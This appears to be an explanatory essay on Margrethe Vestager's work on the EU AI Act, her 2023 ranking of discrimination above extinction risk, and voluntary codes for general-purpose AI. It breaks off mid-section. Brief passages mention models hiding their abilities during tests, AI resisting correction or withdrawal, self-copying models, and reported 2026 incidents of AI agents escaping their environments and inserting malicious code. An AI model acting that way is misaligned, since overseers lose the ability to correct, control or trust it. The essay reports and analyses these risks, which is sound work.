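# Margrethe Vestager on the EU AI Act, discrimination and extinction risk

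## Vestager's career and the design of the AI Act

Margrethe Vestager is a Danish politician who became one of the world's best-known regulators of technology companies while at the European Commission, the EU's executive body. She was competition commissioner from November 2014 to November 2024, responsible for EU cases on cartels, mergers, market dominance and state subsidies. In December 2019 she also became Executive Vice-President for "A Europe Fit for the Digital Age", which put her in charge of the Commission's digital policy while the EU wrote the AI Act, its regulation on artificial intelligence. The Commission proposed the Act in April 2021, and it has been in force since August 2024.

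Before she came to Brussels, Vestager was Denmark's minister of education from 1998 to 2001 and, for part of that time, minister for church affairs. She led the centrist Social Liberal Party from 2007 to 2014 and was minister for the economy and the interior from 2011. As commissioner she became known for fining Google and ordering Apple to pay Ireland €13 billion in back taxes. Her main post since leaving the Commission is chair of the board of the Technical University of Denmark, according to *Margrethe Vestager*, a profile page by the Brussels think tank Bruegel.

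### How the EU makes a law, and who made this one

An EU law of this kind starts with the Commission, whose members jointly adopt a proposal. The proposal then goes to the directly elected European Parliament and to the Council, which is made up of ministers from the national governments. Parliament and Council each decide on their own amendments, and the law passes only if both adopt the same text. They usually agree on that text in trilogues, which are closed negotiations that include the Commission. For the AI Act, this process took more than three years. EU Monitor's *COM(2021)206* (2021) dates the proposal to 21 April 2021 and the final decision to 13 June 2024. Because the Act is a regulation, it applies directly in every member state.

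Vestager can fairly be said to have steered work on the AI Act up to April 2021. She coordinated digital policy across the Commission, took part in closed-door discussions of AI policy at Bruegel, answered Parliament's questions about the plans and presented them to the press. The ALDE Party, her European party, went further in *With new rules on AI, the EU spearheads development of global norms*, describing her as overseeing the initiative and Thierry Breton as supporting it. That understates Breton's role. As commissioner for the internal market, the Frenchman was in charge of the department whose officials drafted the text, and he presented it alongside her, as Agence Europe's *European Commission proposes new rules on artificial intelligence* reported. The two clashed more than once during their term, in public and in private. Because the drafts were published in the Commission's name,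 it is hard to say which ideas were hers, which were Breton's and which came from their officials.

The project began before Vestager had the digital portfolio. The Commission had set up a group of 52 AI experts in 2018, and its president, Ursula von der Leyen, had already promised AI legislation in her programme for the new term. "Steering" also describes Vestager's role poorly after April 2021, because Parliament and Council rewrote large parts of the text and she missed much of the final negotiations. She took leave in September 2023 to run for president of the European Investment Bank and returned only after losing that race in December. The European Commission (2024) dates the political agreement on the Act to the same month.

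### The White Paper of February 2020

Digital Watch's *Vestager promises EU ethical rules for AI* reports that at her confirmation hearing in 2019, Vestager promised ethical, human-centred AI rules within the first 100 days of the new term and said she would be careful not to over-regulate. On 19 February 2020, within that deadline, the Commission published a White Paper that set out policy options and invited comments but contained no draft law.

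Its main idea was to separate high-risk uses of AI from all others. A use would normally count as high-risk only if it fell in a sector where significant risks are likely, such as healthcare, transport, energy or parts of the public sector, and was also risky in itself. The Commission gave a hospital's appointment system as an example of a use that would not normally qualify, because a scheduling fault will rarely do enough damage to justify a law. Recruitment software and remote biometric identification (recognising people at a distance by their faces or other bodily traits) would count as high-risk in any sector.

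High-risk systems would face binding requirements on training data, record-keeping, information, accuracy and human oversight. Developers of other systems could apply for a voluntary quality label. The Commission did not include banking among its example sectors, but it used a refused credit card application to illustrate what human review might look like.

Facial recognition drew most of the attention. In January 2020 Vestager warned members of Parliament that the technology could threaten data protection and the right to assemble, according to Competition Policy International's *Vestager Wants "Particularly High" AI Standards*. Shortly before the paper was published, she told journalists that facial recognition breached EU data protection law in several ways. Digital Watch's *EU Commissioner argues facial recognition tech breaches EU data protection rules* quotes her summary of the paper's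 message as "let's pause and figure out" whether any circumstances justify its remote use.

The published paper contained no pause. Earlier leaked drafts had floated a ban of two to three years, but *Europe aims to take global lead with strategies on AI, data*, from the privacy professionals' association IAPP, noted that the final version stopped well short of one. The Commission relied on existing data protection law, which already forbids such identification except on limited grounds, and promised a broad European debate about exceptions. Critics wanted more, and in Statewatch's *EU backtracks on plans to ban facial recognition*, Diego Naranjo of the campaign group European Digital Rights calls on the EU to prevent the deployment of mass surveillance technology whose effects nobody fully understands. Vestager's "pause" was an interpretation of existing law, and it placed no new restriction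 on a police force that believed it had a legal ground.

According to IAPP, she said when presenting the package that AI runs from "nice to have to life or death" and that "with new technology should not come new values". She also promoted the technology. AlgorithmWatch's *EU Commission publishes white paper on AI regulation 20 days before schedule* noted that she spoke of an "urgency" to make the most of AI, and criticized the Commission for treating automated systems as an opportunity with minor, correctable problems.

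Vestager admitted that the line between high-risk and other uses was unfinished. When the German MEP Sergey Lagodinsky asked for the criteria before the paper came out, she replied "We don't have an answer yet", according to Agence Europe's *Margrethe Vestager and Thierry Breton give a taste of their plans*. By the end of June nearly 1,200 people and organisations had sent comments, and she still had no formula. In a speech summarised in MLex's *AI consultation yet to find 'silver bullet' to discern high-risk applications* (2020), she said that mass surveillance was an obvious case but other areas were harder. Politico's Delcker, covering the same consultation, reported her warning that AI can discriminate and amplify existing prejudices.

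### The April 2021 proposal

In response, the Commission's April 2021 draft replaced the two-part test based on sectors with a list of high-risk uses, which the Commission could add to within set areas. At the launch, in *Speech by Executive Vice-President Vestager at the press conference*, Vestager described the result as a pyramid with four levels, in which the rules get stricter as the risk to people's lives rises.

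**Prohibited uses.** The European Commission proposed four bans:

- subliminal techniques that distort a person's behaviour in a way likely to cause physical or psychological harm
- systems that do the same by exploiting a group's vulnerability through age or disability
- social scoring by public authorities, where the score leads to unjustified or unrelated bad treatment
- live remote biometric identification by police in public places, with exceptions

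Vestager's example of manipulation was a talking toy that gets a child to do something dangerous. Her example of social scoring was a citizen whose late rent or traffic offences lower his score, which then affects how officials treat him or how a bank handles his credit request. The ban on social scoring covered only public authorities and those acting for them, so it would not have applied to a bank that built such a score on its own behalf.

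Vestager called the exceptions for police "very narrow" and gave the search for a missing child as an example. The draft also let police use live identification to prevent a terrorist attack or an imminent threat to life, and to find suspects of listed crimes with a maximum sentence of at least three years. A judge or independent authority would normally have to approve each use first, but the exception for suspects was still much wider than her example suggests.

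The draft allowed **high-risk uses**, subject to conditions. A system could be high-risk because it was a safety component of a product that already needed an outside safety check, such as a lift or a medical device. It could also be high-risk because it was on the draft's list of sensitive uses, which covered biometric identification, critical infrastructure, education, employment, access to essential services, policing, migration and the courts. Vestager mentioned software that sorts job applications, systems that decide who deserves a mortgage, and self-driving cars. Cars fit the category less well, since the European Commission's *Explanatory Memorandum* explains that the regulation would not apply to them directly and would only feed into later rules for them.

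She summed up the conditions as five duties for the provider, the company that develops the system or puts it on the market. Providers had to use high-quality data to avoid biased results, document how the system works, inform the organisations that use it, make human oversight possible, and meet standards of accuracy and cybersecurity.

**Transparency duties.** A chatbot that books tickets could operate freely as long as people knew they were dealing with a machine.

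Vestager put the great majority of AI applications in the **minimal risk** category, which got no new obligations. These included spam filters and software that cuts waste in a factory.

The fines also had levels. A company that used AI in a prohibited way risked a fine of up to €30 million or 6% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever was higher. Most other breaches carried a maximum of €20 million or 4%, and misleading the authorities carried a maximum of €10 million or 2%. Vestager mentioned the 6% only for banned uses, but the European Commission had also put failure to meet the data requirements for high-risk systems in the top bracket. A company that trained a hiring tool on bad data could therefore face the same maximum fine as one that sold a manipulative toy. This is the strongest evidence in the draft of how seriously the Commission took discrimination.

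### Why the duties attach to uses

Vestager said the framework "doesn't look at AI technology itself" but at how people use AI and what for. The same statistical method can sort spam or rank mortgage applicants, and a mistake could mean a few lost emails or the loss of a home. A rule about the method would be far too strict for the spam filter or far too lax for the bank. A rule about the use can also still apply after the method is replaced, which matters when a law takes three years to pass.

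The European Commission also took cost into account. It considered options ranging from a voluntary label to binding requirements for all AI, and chose binding rules for high-risk systems only, with voluntary codes for the rest. It estimated that compliance would add roughly €6,000 to €7,000 to the cost of a high-risk system worth €170,000, with up to €7,500 more for verification. The organisation using the system would spend another €5,000 to €8,000 a year on human oversight. The Commission's own scrutiny board gave the first version of this analysis a negative opinion after a meeting in December 2020, then approved a revised version in March 2021.

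An annex to the draft listed the programming techniques that counted as AI. The law would apply only to systems built with those techniques, and how strictly it applied would depend on their use. The draft classified systems by their "intended purpose", which was a poor fit for a model that can write poems, code and credit reports and has no particular use, so lawmakers later added separate rules for general-purpose AI models.

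### A bank's credit-scoring system, step by step

Under the 2021 draft of the AI Act, a bank that builds its own software to predict which mortgage applicants will repay is both the provider and the user.

The bank first has to classify the system. The high-risk list included scoring the creditworthiness of individuals, because the score determines who gets money and, through that, housing, electricity or a phone contract. The European Commission added that such systems may perpetuate old patterns of discrimination, for example by racial or ethnic origin, disability, age or sexual orientation, or create new ones. Small providers that built a scoring system for their own use were exempt, on the grounds that their impact was very limited and customers could go elsewhere. That exemption does little to help an applicant whom a small lender's software has wrongly turned down. Our bank is large,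 so the duties apply.

Next, the bank has to manage risk by identifying the foreseeable ways its system could do harm and testing the system before launch. The bank chooses the measures for these tests itself, but the measures and their thresholds must be fixed in advance.

The bank then turns to the data, the step meant to catch discrimination. Article 10 of the draft required training and test data to be relevant, representative, free of errors and complete, with suitable statistical properties for the groups of people the system would score. The bank had to check the data for possible biases and gaps. Where strictly necessary, it could process sensitive information such as ethnic origin, which data protection law otherwise restricts, because a bank that does not know who belongs to which group will struggle to see that it treats one of them worse.

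A check like this should easily find some problems. If the bank trained its model almost entirely on the loans of middle-aged men, the check would reveal the gap in the data and the bank would have to fill it.

Other problems are harder to fix. Suppose the bank has accurate records of 50,000 past mortgages, with minority borrowers represented in the right proportion. The model learns that borrowers in certain postcodes defaulted more often and gives lower scores to everyone who lives there. If many minority applicants live in those postcodes, the model will reject reliable payers among them, even though it is never given their ethnicity. The records may also be incomplete in a way that no cleaning can repair, because the bank never learned whether the people it refused would have paid.

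The duty to examine data for bias might still reveal this. Suppose the bank finds that its model approves 70 of every 100 majority applicants and 55 of every 100 minority applicants. Article 10 did not specify whether a gap of 15 points was acceptable. That would depend on existing discrimination law, which the Act was meant to complement, and on whether the postcode rule had a good enough legal justification. The Commission knew about this kind of harm, because its White Paper had described risks that come from correlations a system finds in a large dataset, even when the original design has no flaw.

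After the data work, the bank writes its technical documentation and builds in automatic logs so that an inspector can later trace what the system did. The instructions for loan officers have to state how accurate the system is and how well it performs for the groups it will score. Preparing these figures gives the bank a second chance to spot the gap, if it breaks its results down by the relevant groups.

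Under the human oversight requirement, the officers must understand the system's limits, watch for their own tendency to trust it too much, and be able to ignore or reverse a score. An officer who sees one file at a time can correct an obviously wrong score, but cannot easily notice that a whole neighbourhood is scoring low, because that only shows in the totals.

Finally, the bank checks its own compliance. The White Paper had referred to an "objective" assessment before launch and to independent testing centres. For most systems on the list of sensitive uses, including credit scoring, the draft required only internal checks by the provider, backed by inspection afterwards. The European Commission argued that the sector was moving fast and that expertise in auditing AI was only now developing. It also reported that more than half of those who commented on enforcement, especially business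 associations, favoured self-assessment combined with later enforcement. So the bank completes the paperwork, attaches the CE mark, registers the system in a public EU database and starts scoring customers.

From then on it has to monitor the system and report malfunctions that breach fundamental rights. Banking supervisors would enforce the rules. It is unclear whether the postcode model is "malfunctioning", since it does what its designers built it to do. The draft gave the rejected applicant no right to complain to the authorities or to receive an explanation. She would have to rely on data protection and discrimination law, which she could do only if she suspected something was wrong.

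### What changed before the final text

Parliament and Council kept the pyramid and most of the high-risk duties. Several of their changes bear directly on the bank.

| | Proposal, April 2021 | AI Act, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Representative, free of errors and complete | Sufficiently representative and, to the best extent possible, free of errors and complete |
| Maximum fine for breaching the data rules | €30 million or 6% of turnover | €15 million or 3% |
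| Maximum fine for a prohibited use | €30 million or 6% | €35 million or 7% |
| Small lenders' own scoring systems | Exempt | Covered |
| Assessment of the effect on people's rights before first use | No such duty | Lenders must carry one out |
| Rejected applicants | No right to complain or to an explanation | Both rights |
| Social scoring | Ban covers public authorities | Ban covers private companies too |

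The softer data standard was probably unavoidable, as no large real dataset is free of errors. The change to the fines is more telling, because bad data no longer falls in the same penalty bracket as a banned use and its maximum fine has halved. However, the rights assessment makes a lender consider who the system might harm in its actual setting, which a check on training data cannot do, and an applicant who can ask for an explanation has a starting point for challenging a decision.

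Lawmakers also exempted some systems on the high-risk list from the high-risk duties if they pose no significant risk, for instance because they perform only a narrow procedural task. Systems that profile individuals do not qualify for this exemption, so the duties still apply to credit scoring. The final text also bans more practices, including emotion recognition in workplaces and schools and the untargeted scraping of facial images to build recognition databases. The EU has since postponed the high-risk duties, giving banks longer to prepare than the 2024 text did.

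## The June 2023 remark that discrimination outweighs extinction

Vestager also used the example of a mortgage applicant in an interview that the BBC published on 14 June 2023, the day the European Parliament voted on its version of the AI Act. Asked about warnings that AI could wipe out humanity, she said that the risk "may exist" but that she thought it unlikely. She was more worried that people would be misjudged because of the group they belonged to. Global Government Forum's *AI could deny vulnerable citizens public services, fears EU chief* quotes the two places where she expected this to happen, a bank deciding on a mortgage and "social services in your municipality". She feared that gender, colour and postal code would count against people. She gave no figure for the likelihood of extinction and no time period for it.

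### The warnings she was answering

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a US nonprofit that works on catastrophic risks, had published an open letter calling for a pause of at least six months in training any AI system more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model. The signatories included Elon Musk and the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio. They wanted governments to impose a moratorium if AI companies did not quickly agree to pause.

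A one-sentence statement from the Center for AI Safety followed in May. Hundreds of researchers and executives, including the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, declared that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a "global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) cites a July 2023 poll in which 70% of 1,001 US voters agreed with the statement, although only about 40% of 273 Harvard undergraduates did a year later.

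Vestager told the BBC that a pause was unrealistic because nobody could enforce it or make sure that everyone took part, and some developers would use it to overtake the rest. This is a serious objection to a voluntary pause, but a weaker one to a government-imposed moratorium, which the signatories had proposed as a fallback. It also applies in part to her own alternative, the AI Act. The Act binds companies that do business in the EU, but a laboratory elsewhere can train whatever it likes as long as it keeps the result off the European market.

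She preferred rules that could be passed quickly. AI regulation had to be a "global affair", she said, but nobody should expect a UN agreement soon, and it was better to have "80% now" than 100% never and to correct the rules later. Even in this interview, she had another large worry besides discrimination. She warned that someone who can scan a person's social media feed can build a detailed profile and use it to manipulate them, and she feared that society would stop functioning if the public no longer believed anything.

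### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The best support for Vestager's ranking comes from the Netherlands, where the tax authority pays parents a childcare allowance. From 2013 it used a self-learning model to choose which applications to check. The model learned from earlier applications that officials had marked as correct or incorrect, then gave each new one a risk score. An official reviewed the applications with the highest scores but was not told why the model had picked them. One indicator was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. The Dutch data protection authority later found this use of nationality unlawful and discriminatory.

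Selection could ruin a family financially. Officials stopped payments while they investigated, and they could reclaim the whole allowance, often tens of thousands of euros, over a missing signature or a small unpaid contribution. Early estimates were that about 26,000 parents had been wrongly accused, and the government has since recognised around 40,000 as victims. The cabinet resigned over the affair in January 2021.

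It is harder to establish how much of this the model caused. Many families came under suspicion because human investigators had targeted their childminding agency and stopped payments to every parent who used it. Officials reclaimed the full amount over minor errors because of how they and the courts read the law. Removing nationality from the model would therefore have spared some families but left many others in debt. Still, the scandal shows how quickly a biased score can ruin people when the authority using it is harsh and appeals fail, even with technology from 2013.

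The problem is also hard to fix technically. In 2025 journalists from MIT Technology Review, Lighthouse Reports and the newspaper Trouw described how Amsterdam had tried to build a fair model for selecting welfare applications to investigate. The first version wrongly flagged applicants with a migration background too often. The city's developers reweighted the training data, and in tests most of the gap disappeared. When they tried the model on real applications, it wrongly flagged Dutch nationals and women too often instead, and the city dropped it.

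The human oversight that the AI Act requires for high-risk systems may catch less bias than lawmakers hope. In a 2025 experiment, Kyra Wilson and colleagues at the University of Washington had 528 people choose between job applicants with the help of simulated AI recommendations. Without recommendations, or with unbiased ones, participants picked white and non-white applicants at about the same rate. When the recommendations were strongly biased, participants followed them up to about 90% of the time. These were online volunteers with nothing at stake, and professional recruiters might resist biased recommendations more.

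### A small probability of a very large loss

None of this settles which risk matters more. Vestager compared the two mainly by how likely they are, but how much a risk matters also depends on how bad it would be. As an invented example, suppose that biased systems seriously harm 2 million people a year for 20 years, that one death is as bad as 50 such harms, and that the chance of extinction over the same 20 years is 1%.

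| Illustrative figures | Discrimination | Extinction |
|---|---|---|
| People affected | 40 million harmed | 8 billion killed |
| Probability | 100% | 1% |
| Expected harm, counted in deaths | 0.8 million | 80 million |
| Share of it that a new law would prevent | 25% | 0.1% |
| Expected harm prevented | 200,000 | 80,000 |

On these assumptions, extinction is the larger problem by a factor of 100, even though it will probably never happen. The two would be equal if the chance of extinction were 1 in 10,000. Someone who calls the likelihood small could mean 1%, which makes extinction the larger problem, or 1 in a million, which makes discrimination larger. Extinction would count for much more if the comparison included the future generations who would never be born.

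The last two rows support Vestager's remark. A legislator has to choose what the next law should address. A law against biased credit scoring might prevent a quarter of the damage, while nobody in 2023 could say with much confidence which law would make extinction less likely. If the best available measure removes only a thousandth of the extinction risk, the discrimination law does more good. But it loses that advantage if the extinction measure removes even a quarter of one percent of the risk.

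Defenders of her position can also object to the 1%. A bank's rejection rates can be measured, but the probability of extinction is a matter of judgement, and specialists disagree widely about it. Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in 2023. The median answer was 5% for extinction or a similarly severe loss of human power, but many respondents gave much lower or higher figures. One expert quoted in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) said the top misconception in this area is that catastrophe is impossible. Another thought the most pressing current risk was companies using AI unethically.

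This uncertainty is a good reason to distrust any precise result, including the 80 million in the table, but not to treat the risk as negligible, because an unknown probability may turn out to be higher than expected as easily as lower. Only the part of Vestager's argument about action still holds. In 2023 the EU had a draft law on discrimination by AI systems and people who knew how to enforce such rules, but it had nothing comparable for extinction.

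### "Individual existential threats"

Ten months later, Vestager gave a fuller version of her argument at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton. In *Speech by Executive Vice President Vestager on technology and politics*, Vestager (2024) said the debate about existential risks to humanity was "worth having" but should not distract from risks that people already face and that are "existential to humans". By these she meant decisions about a mortgage, a university place or the right medical treatment. She added mass surveillance, the oppression of minorities and predictive policing, in which the police target people for what an algorithm expects them to do.

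The wordplay obscures a real difference. A refused mortgage can change the course of someone's life, but the applicant can appeal, try another bank or campaign for a better law, whereas nobody can correct an extinction. Vestager also broadened the "alignment problem", the researchers' term for the difficulty of making AI systems reliably pursue what people want, to include making sure that AI does not amplify existing injustices. There is some overlap, since a biased hiring tool may also be doing something its owners did not want. But a lender can fix a biased score by changing or withdrawing the software, and the people who fear extinction are worried about systems that would resist being changed or withdrawn.

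In an interview after the lecture, she argued that dealing with "individual existential threats first" would give society "a much better go" at the threats to humanity, as Axios reported in *AI is repeating A-bomb's story, says EU tech overseer*. This is a stronger argument than the one from likelihood because it gives a reason to work on present harms first without assuming that extinction is improbable.

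Some of what regulators build to fight discrimination would also help with extinction risk. Inspectors who learn to demand technical documents from a bank's software supplier can demand them from an AI laboratory. Vestager told Axios that trust depended on bodies such as the EU's AI Office and the American and British safety institutes, and that a "red-teaming sector" should develop. Red-teamers attack AI systems to find their weaknesses, and they could work on both problems. Other skills would not transfer, since comparing approval rates across ethnic groups does not teach an inspector how to tell whether a model is hiding its abilities during a test.

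Addressing discrimination "first" also assumes that the larger danger will come later. The EU did not follow this order. Its obligations for general-purpose AI models began to apply in August 2025, but it postponed those for high-risk systems such as credit scoring.

Her nuclear comparison also fits poorly with the BBC remark. Governments built the system of nuclear inspections because a nuclear war would have been unbearable, not because they thought one was likely in any given year. In Princeton she compared the present to 1955, shortly before the founding of the International Atomic Energy Agency, and said that the only real guarantee of safe AI would take "everyone or no one". She had told the BBC not to expect a UN approach soon. The two positions are compatible if national rules are the first step and a global agreement the last, which is roughly how she presented them. But in wanting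 universal governance modelled on nuclear arms control, she was taking the possibility of catastrophe more seriously than the BBC interview alone would suggest.

### Do extinction warnings distract people?

Many critics of the May 2023 statement shared the worry about distraction raised in the Princeton lecture. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three preregistered survey experiments that tested this worry with 10,800 participants in the United States and Britain. Participants read news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic danger, as a source of immediate problems such as bias, or as beneficial. The researchers then measured their concern about different AI risks.

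The catastrophic headlines made people more worried about catastrophe but did not reduce their concern about immediate harms. Participants in all groups were much more concerned about immediate harms than existential ones, which is also how Vestager ranked them. Hoes told the University of Zurich's news service that discussing long-term risks does not "automatically" take attention away from present problems.

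Reading a few headlines is very different from running a ministry, where officials have limited time and money. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) treats the result as evidence that individuals aren't distracted, but leaves open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention. It also cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential governance agendas can draw attention away from documented harms. The AI Act is a small piece of evidence against this, because lawmakers added rules for general-purpose models and gave rejected loan applicants new rights during the months when extinction was in the headlines.

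### Von der Leyen's change of emphasis

The Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, took a different line from Vestager in public. In her State of the Union address of September 2023, von der Leyen (2023) read the whole extinction statement aloud to the European Parliament and warned against underestimating "the very real threats". She then made more modest proposals, calling for the quick adoption of the AI Act, an international panel of scientists modelled on the one for climate change, and access to European supercomputers for start-ups. Her "number one priority" was human-centric, transparent and responsible AI, which was in line with Vestager's position. In 2023 the two differed more in the risk they emphasised than in what they wanted the EU to do.

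By September 2026 the gap had widened. Von der Leyen told Parliament that AI companies' chief executives wanted to slow down on "self-recursive models", meaning AI that improves itself, and that Europe should be equally clear. *What Von der Leyen’s State of the Union Means for Europe’s Tech Ambitions* (Soares and Jahangir, 2026) reports that she pointed to recent incidents in which AI agents had escaped their environments and inserted malicious code. The European Commission's *State of the Union 2026* (2026) describes her plan to bring the main laboratories together and support their efforts to "pace the frontier". Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had introduced that phrase four days earlier in an essay urging competitors to slow down.

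Vestager's old objection to a pause also applies here. Stanciuc (2026), in *Ursula Von der Leyen backs AI slowdown in State of the Union address*, noted that the president gave no date for the meeting and named no companies. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Musk had backed Amodei, but Mark Zuckerberg of Meta had publicly taken the opposite position the day before the speech. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, the organisation behind the 2023 pause letter, told Soares and Jahangir that Brussels still lacked clear red lines and a plan for any system that could not be shown to remain under human control. Since 2023, several of the companies that would have to slow down have started asking for it, which makes an agreement easier to imagine but no easier to enforce against those that refuse.

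### The 2026 strategy

Vestager had left the Commission by then, but her name appeared that same week on *A Transformative AI Strategy for Europe* (2026), a set of proposals by independent experts for how Europe should prepare for AI powerful enough to transform its economy and security. The introduction lists "loss of control over AI systems" among the threats facing the world, next to cyber and biological attacks carried out with AI. Vestager sat on the strategy's Senior Expert Council with Bengio, who had signed both of the 2023 appeals.

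This does not necessarily show that Vestager changed her mind, because the contributors state that the strategy is not a consensus document and that being listed does not imply endorsing all of it. She was, however, evidently willing to be associated with a text that treats loss of control as a real threat. Council members reviewed drafts and gave strategic advice, and those from outside industry, including Vestager, shared the lead on content with the main researchers.

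Her own published comments address neither extinction nor discrimination. In the statement quoted in *A Nobel laureate and a former EU commissioner say Europe has one year to act* (Stanciuc, 2026), she warned that Europe must not become "a playground for foreign powers" and that AI would transform relationships, learning and jobs at an unprecedented pace. Two weeks later she told the Danish newspaper Børsen that Europe had three to five years to reduce its dependence (Madsen, 2026, *Margrethe Vestager slår alarm*). The strategy's omission of discrimination means little, because its drafters deliberately left out many questions they considered urgent, including how to make AI human-centric. Her association with the document is compatible with her rating the extinction risk higher than she did to the BBC, and also with her thinking it is small but worth preparing for.

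## Voluntary codes and binding rules for general-purpose AI

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, nineteen months after the Commission proposed a law that sorted AI systems by their intended purpose. In her Princeton lecture, Vestager said people had probably never faced a technology with "this much power, but no predefined purpose". She noted that ChatGPT had reached 100 million users in 60 days, while Instagram had taken more than two years.

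Suppose a bank builds its credit-scoring tool on OpenAI's GPT-4. The 2021 draft required the bank to check the training data for bias, even though the bank had never seen the text OpenAI used to train GPT-4. OpenAI had the data and the engineers, but the draft required very little of it because it was not selling a credit-scoring system. The draft therefore put most of the duties on the company less able to carry them out, and any flaw in the model would reappear in every other product built on it.

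The Council adopted its position on the Act in December 2022, days after ChatGPT came out. It largely put off the question of general-purpose systems by leaving the Commission to decide later how the high-risk duties would apply to them. Parliament's committees agreed on specific duties for developers in May 2023, when the Act was still years from applying to anyone.

### The proposal in Luleå

Vestager's answer was a voluntary code of conduct, which she announced on 31 May 2023 at the fourth ministerial meeting of the Trade and Technology Council (TTC) in Luleå, Sweden. The EU and the United States had used the TTC to coordinate technology and trade policy since 2021. The Center for AI Safety had published its statement on extinction risk from AI the day before Vestager's announcement.

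Vestager said the Act would take effect in two and a half to three years at best, which was "obviously way too late" (Blenkinsop, 2023, *EU tech chief sees draft voluntary AI code within weeks*). Before the meeting, she had allowed for "the coming weeks, a few months" of discussion, according to Reuters' *‘We need to act now’*. Afterwards, she promised a draft of the voluntary code within weeks and a final version for companies to sign "very, very soon".

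Vestager gave few details of the code's content. In a tweet she mentioned external audits and watermarking, which puts a hidden mark in AI-generated content so that others can recognise it. The law firm Covington (2023) described the aim as non-binding international standards on audits, transparency and other requirements for developers. IET's *Voluntary AI ethics code could come within weeks, EU chief says* reported that Vestager also hoped to bring in Canada, Britain, Japan and India.

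In the joint statement published by the White House (2023), the two sides agreed to give "special emphasis" to generative AI in an existing roadmap on trustworthy AI. They also launched three expert groups on terminology, standards and the monitoring of risks, which had already produced a list of 65 key terms. The statement contains no code of conduct for AI. Antony Blinken, the US secretary of state, spoke in favour of voluntary codes and said the TTC had "an important role to play in helping establish" them, but the remarks quoted by Newsday (2023) include no deadline or promise of a draft. Vestager had announced a Commission plan that the US government supported in general terms but had not agreed to in writing.

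The Commission had another plan of this kind. Breton had said the week before that he and Alphabet, Google's parent company, aimed to develop a voluntary AI pact.

Vestager objected to a pause in AI development because nobody could enforce it, but nobody could enforce her own voluntary code either. The code had a better chance of success mainly because companies would give up less by following it. Adding a watermark costs a company little, while a company that trained no new models for six months could lose its lead.

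### The G7 code of October 2023

The United States acted first, without the EU. On 21 July 2023 the White House announced voluntary commitments by seven companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, on testing, security, watermarking and public reporting. This was 51 days after the Luleå meeting, so Vestager's timetable was not absurd for one government dealing with seven companies. It took five months to produce a text that all the G7 governments and the EU could accept.

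The G7 leaders published their code on 30 October 2023 as part of the Hiroshima Process, their talks on advanced AI under Japan's chairmanship. Of its eleven points, eight concern how developers handle their own systems. They should:

- test for risks and reduce them before and after release, using outside testers as well as their own
- look for weaknesses and misuse once a system is in use
- publish what their systems can and cannot do
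- share information about incidents with governments and other developers
- adopt and disclose policies for managing risk
- protect their models with physical and digital security
- help users recognise AI-generated content, for example by watermarking, where this is technically feasible
- protect personal data and intellectual property

The other three points encourage safety research, work on problems such as climate change and disease, and international technical standards. Both ideas in Vestager's tweet remained, although external testing had replaced external audits. The governments listed harmful bias and discrimination among the risks that developers should consider, along with models that copy themselves or train other models.

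Vestager later told Axios that the G7 code had grown out of the TTC discussions. This is partly true. The TTC did not create the forum, because the G7 leaders had set up the Hiroshima Process on 19 May 2023, twelve days before the Luleå meeting. But the leaders had not yet called for a code, only for technical standards and international discussions. Covington reported after Luleå that the EU and the United States planned to present their code to the G7 as a joint proposal. The European Commission's *Commission Welcomes G7 Leaders' Agreement on Guiding Principles* (2023) also traces the Commission's work on the code to Vestager's announcement.

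That is the Commission's account of its own influence, and much of the code resembles the commitments the White House had obtained in July. In her lecture on the day of the Axios interview, Vestager credited "the Japanese leadership of the Hiroshima Process". She probably helped put a code on the G7's agenda, but there is little sign that the TTC wrote it.

The Commission expected to announce the first signatories "in the near future". In April 2024 Vestager was still asking for a common system to monitor and evaluate how companies applied the code. The OECD opened a reporting system in February 2025, and in the first round about 20 organisations described their own practices by answering a questionnaire. Their answers make companies easier to compare, but this falls short of the evaluation she wanted, and developers that don't take part face no penalty.

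Vestager co-chaired the TTC's sixth ministerial meeting in Leuven, Belgium, in April 2024. It was the last under President Biden, and the TTC went dormant after Donald Trump returned to office in January 2025. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that in November 2026 Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner now in charge of technology policy, said Brussels was pursuing global AI rules through the G7, the G20 and the UN; she did not mention the TTC.

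### Three months away

Vestager was on unpaid leave from 5 September to 8 December 2023 while she ran for president of the European Investment Bank, the EU's lending arm. EU rules required her to step away from her duties as a commissioner during her candidacy (Murphy, 2023, *EU Commission vice president temporarily steps down*). Didier Reynders of Belgium took over competition and Věra Jourová of the Czech Republic took over digital policy.

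The EU took most of its formal steps on catastrophic AI risk that year within those three months. Von der Leyen read out the extinction statement in Parliament on 13 September. She also subscribed to the G7 code on the EU's behalf, which Jourová had promoted at a UN internet forum in Kyoto a few weeks before its release.

On 1 and 2 November the British government held the first global summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park. Von der Leyen and Jourová represented the Commission. The EU and 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm", deliberately or by accident. The signatories also mentioned bias and privacy, but the summit focused on the dangers of the most advanced systems.

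Breton represented the Commission at the last trilogue on the AI Act, which began on 6 December. Two days later, EU finance ministers chose Spain's Nadia Calviño to lead the European Investment Bank, and *Vestager to return to EU Commission* (Crofts, 2023) reported that morning that Vestager would resume her duties. Late that night, *Statement by Commissioner Breton* (Breton, 2023) announced a deal after 37 hours of talks. The deal's rules for general-purpose AI are not Vestager's work, although she defended the finished Act afterwards.

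### The dispute over foundation models

Parliament had adopted its position in June 2023. It would have required every developer of a foundation model (the term then used for a general-purpose AI model) to identify and reduce foreseeable risks to health, safety, fundamental rights, the environment and democracy. Developers would also have had to vet their training data, test the model throughout its life and register it in an EU database. If the model generated text or images, they would have had to publish a summary of the copyrighted material used in training.

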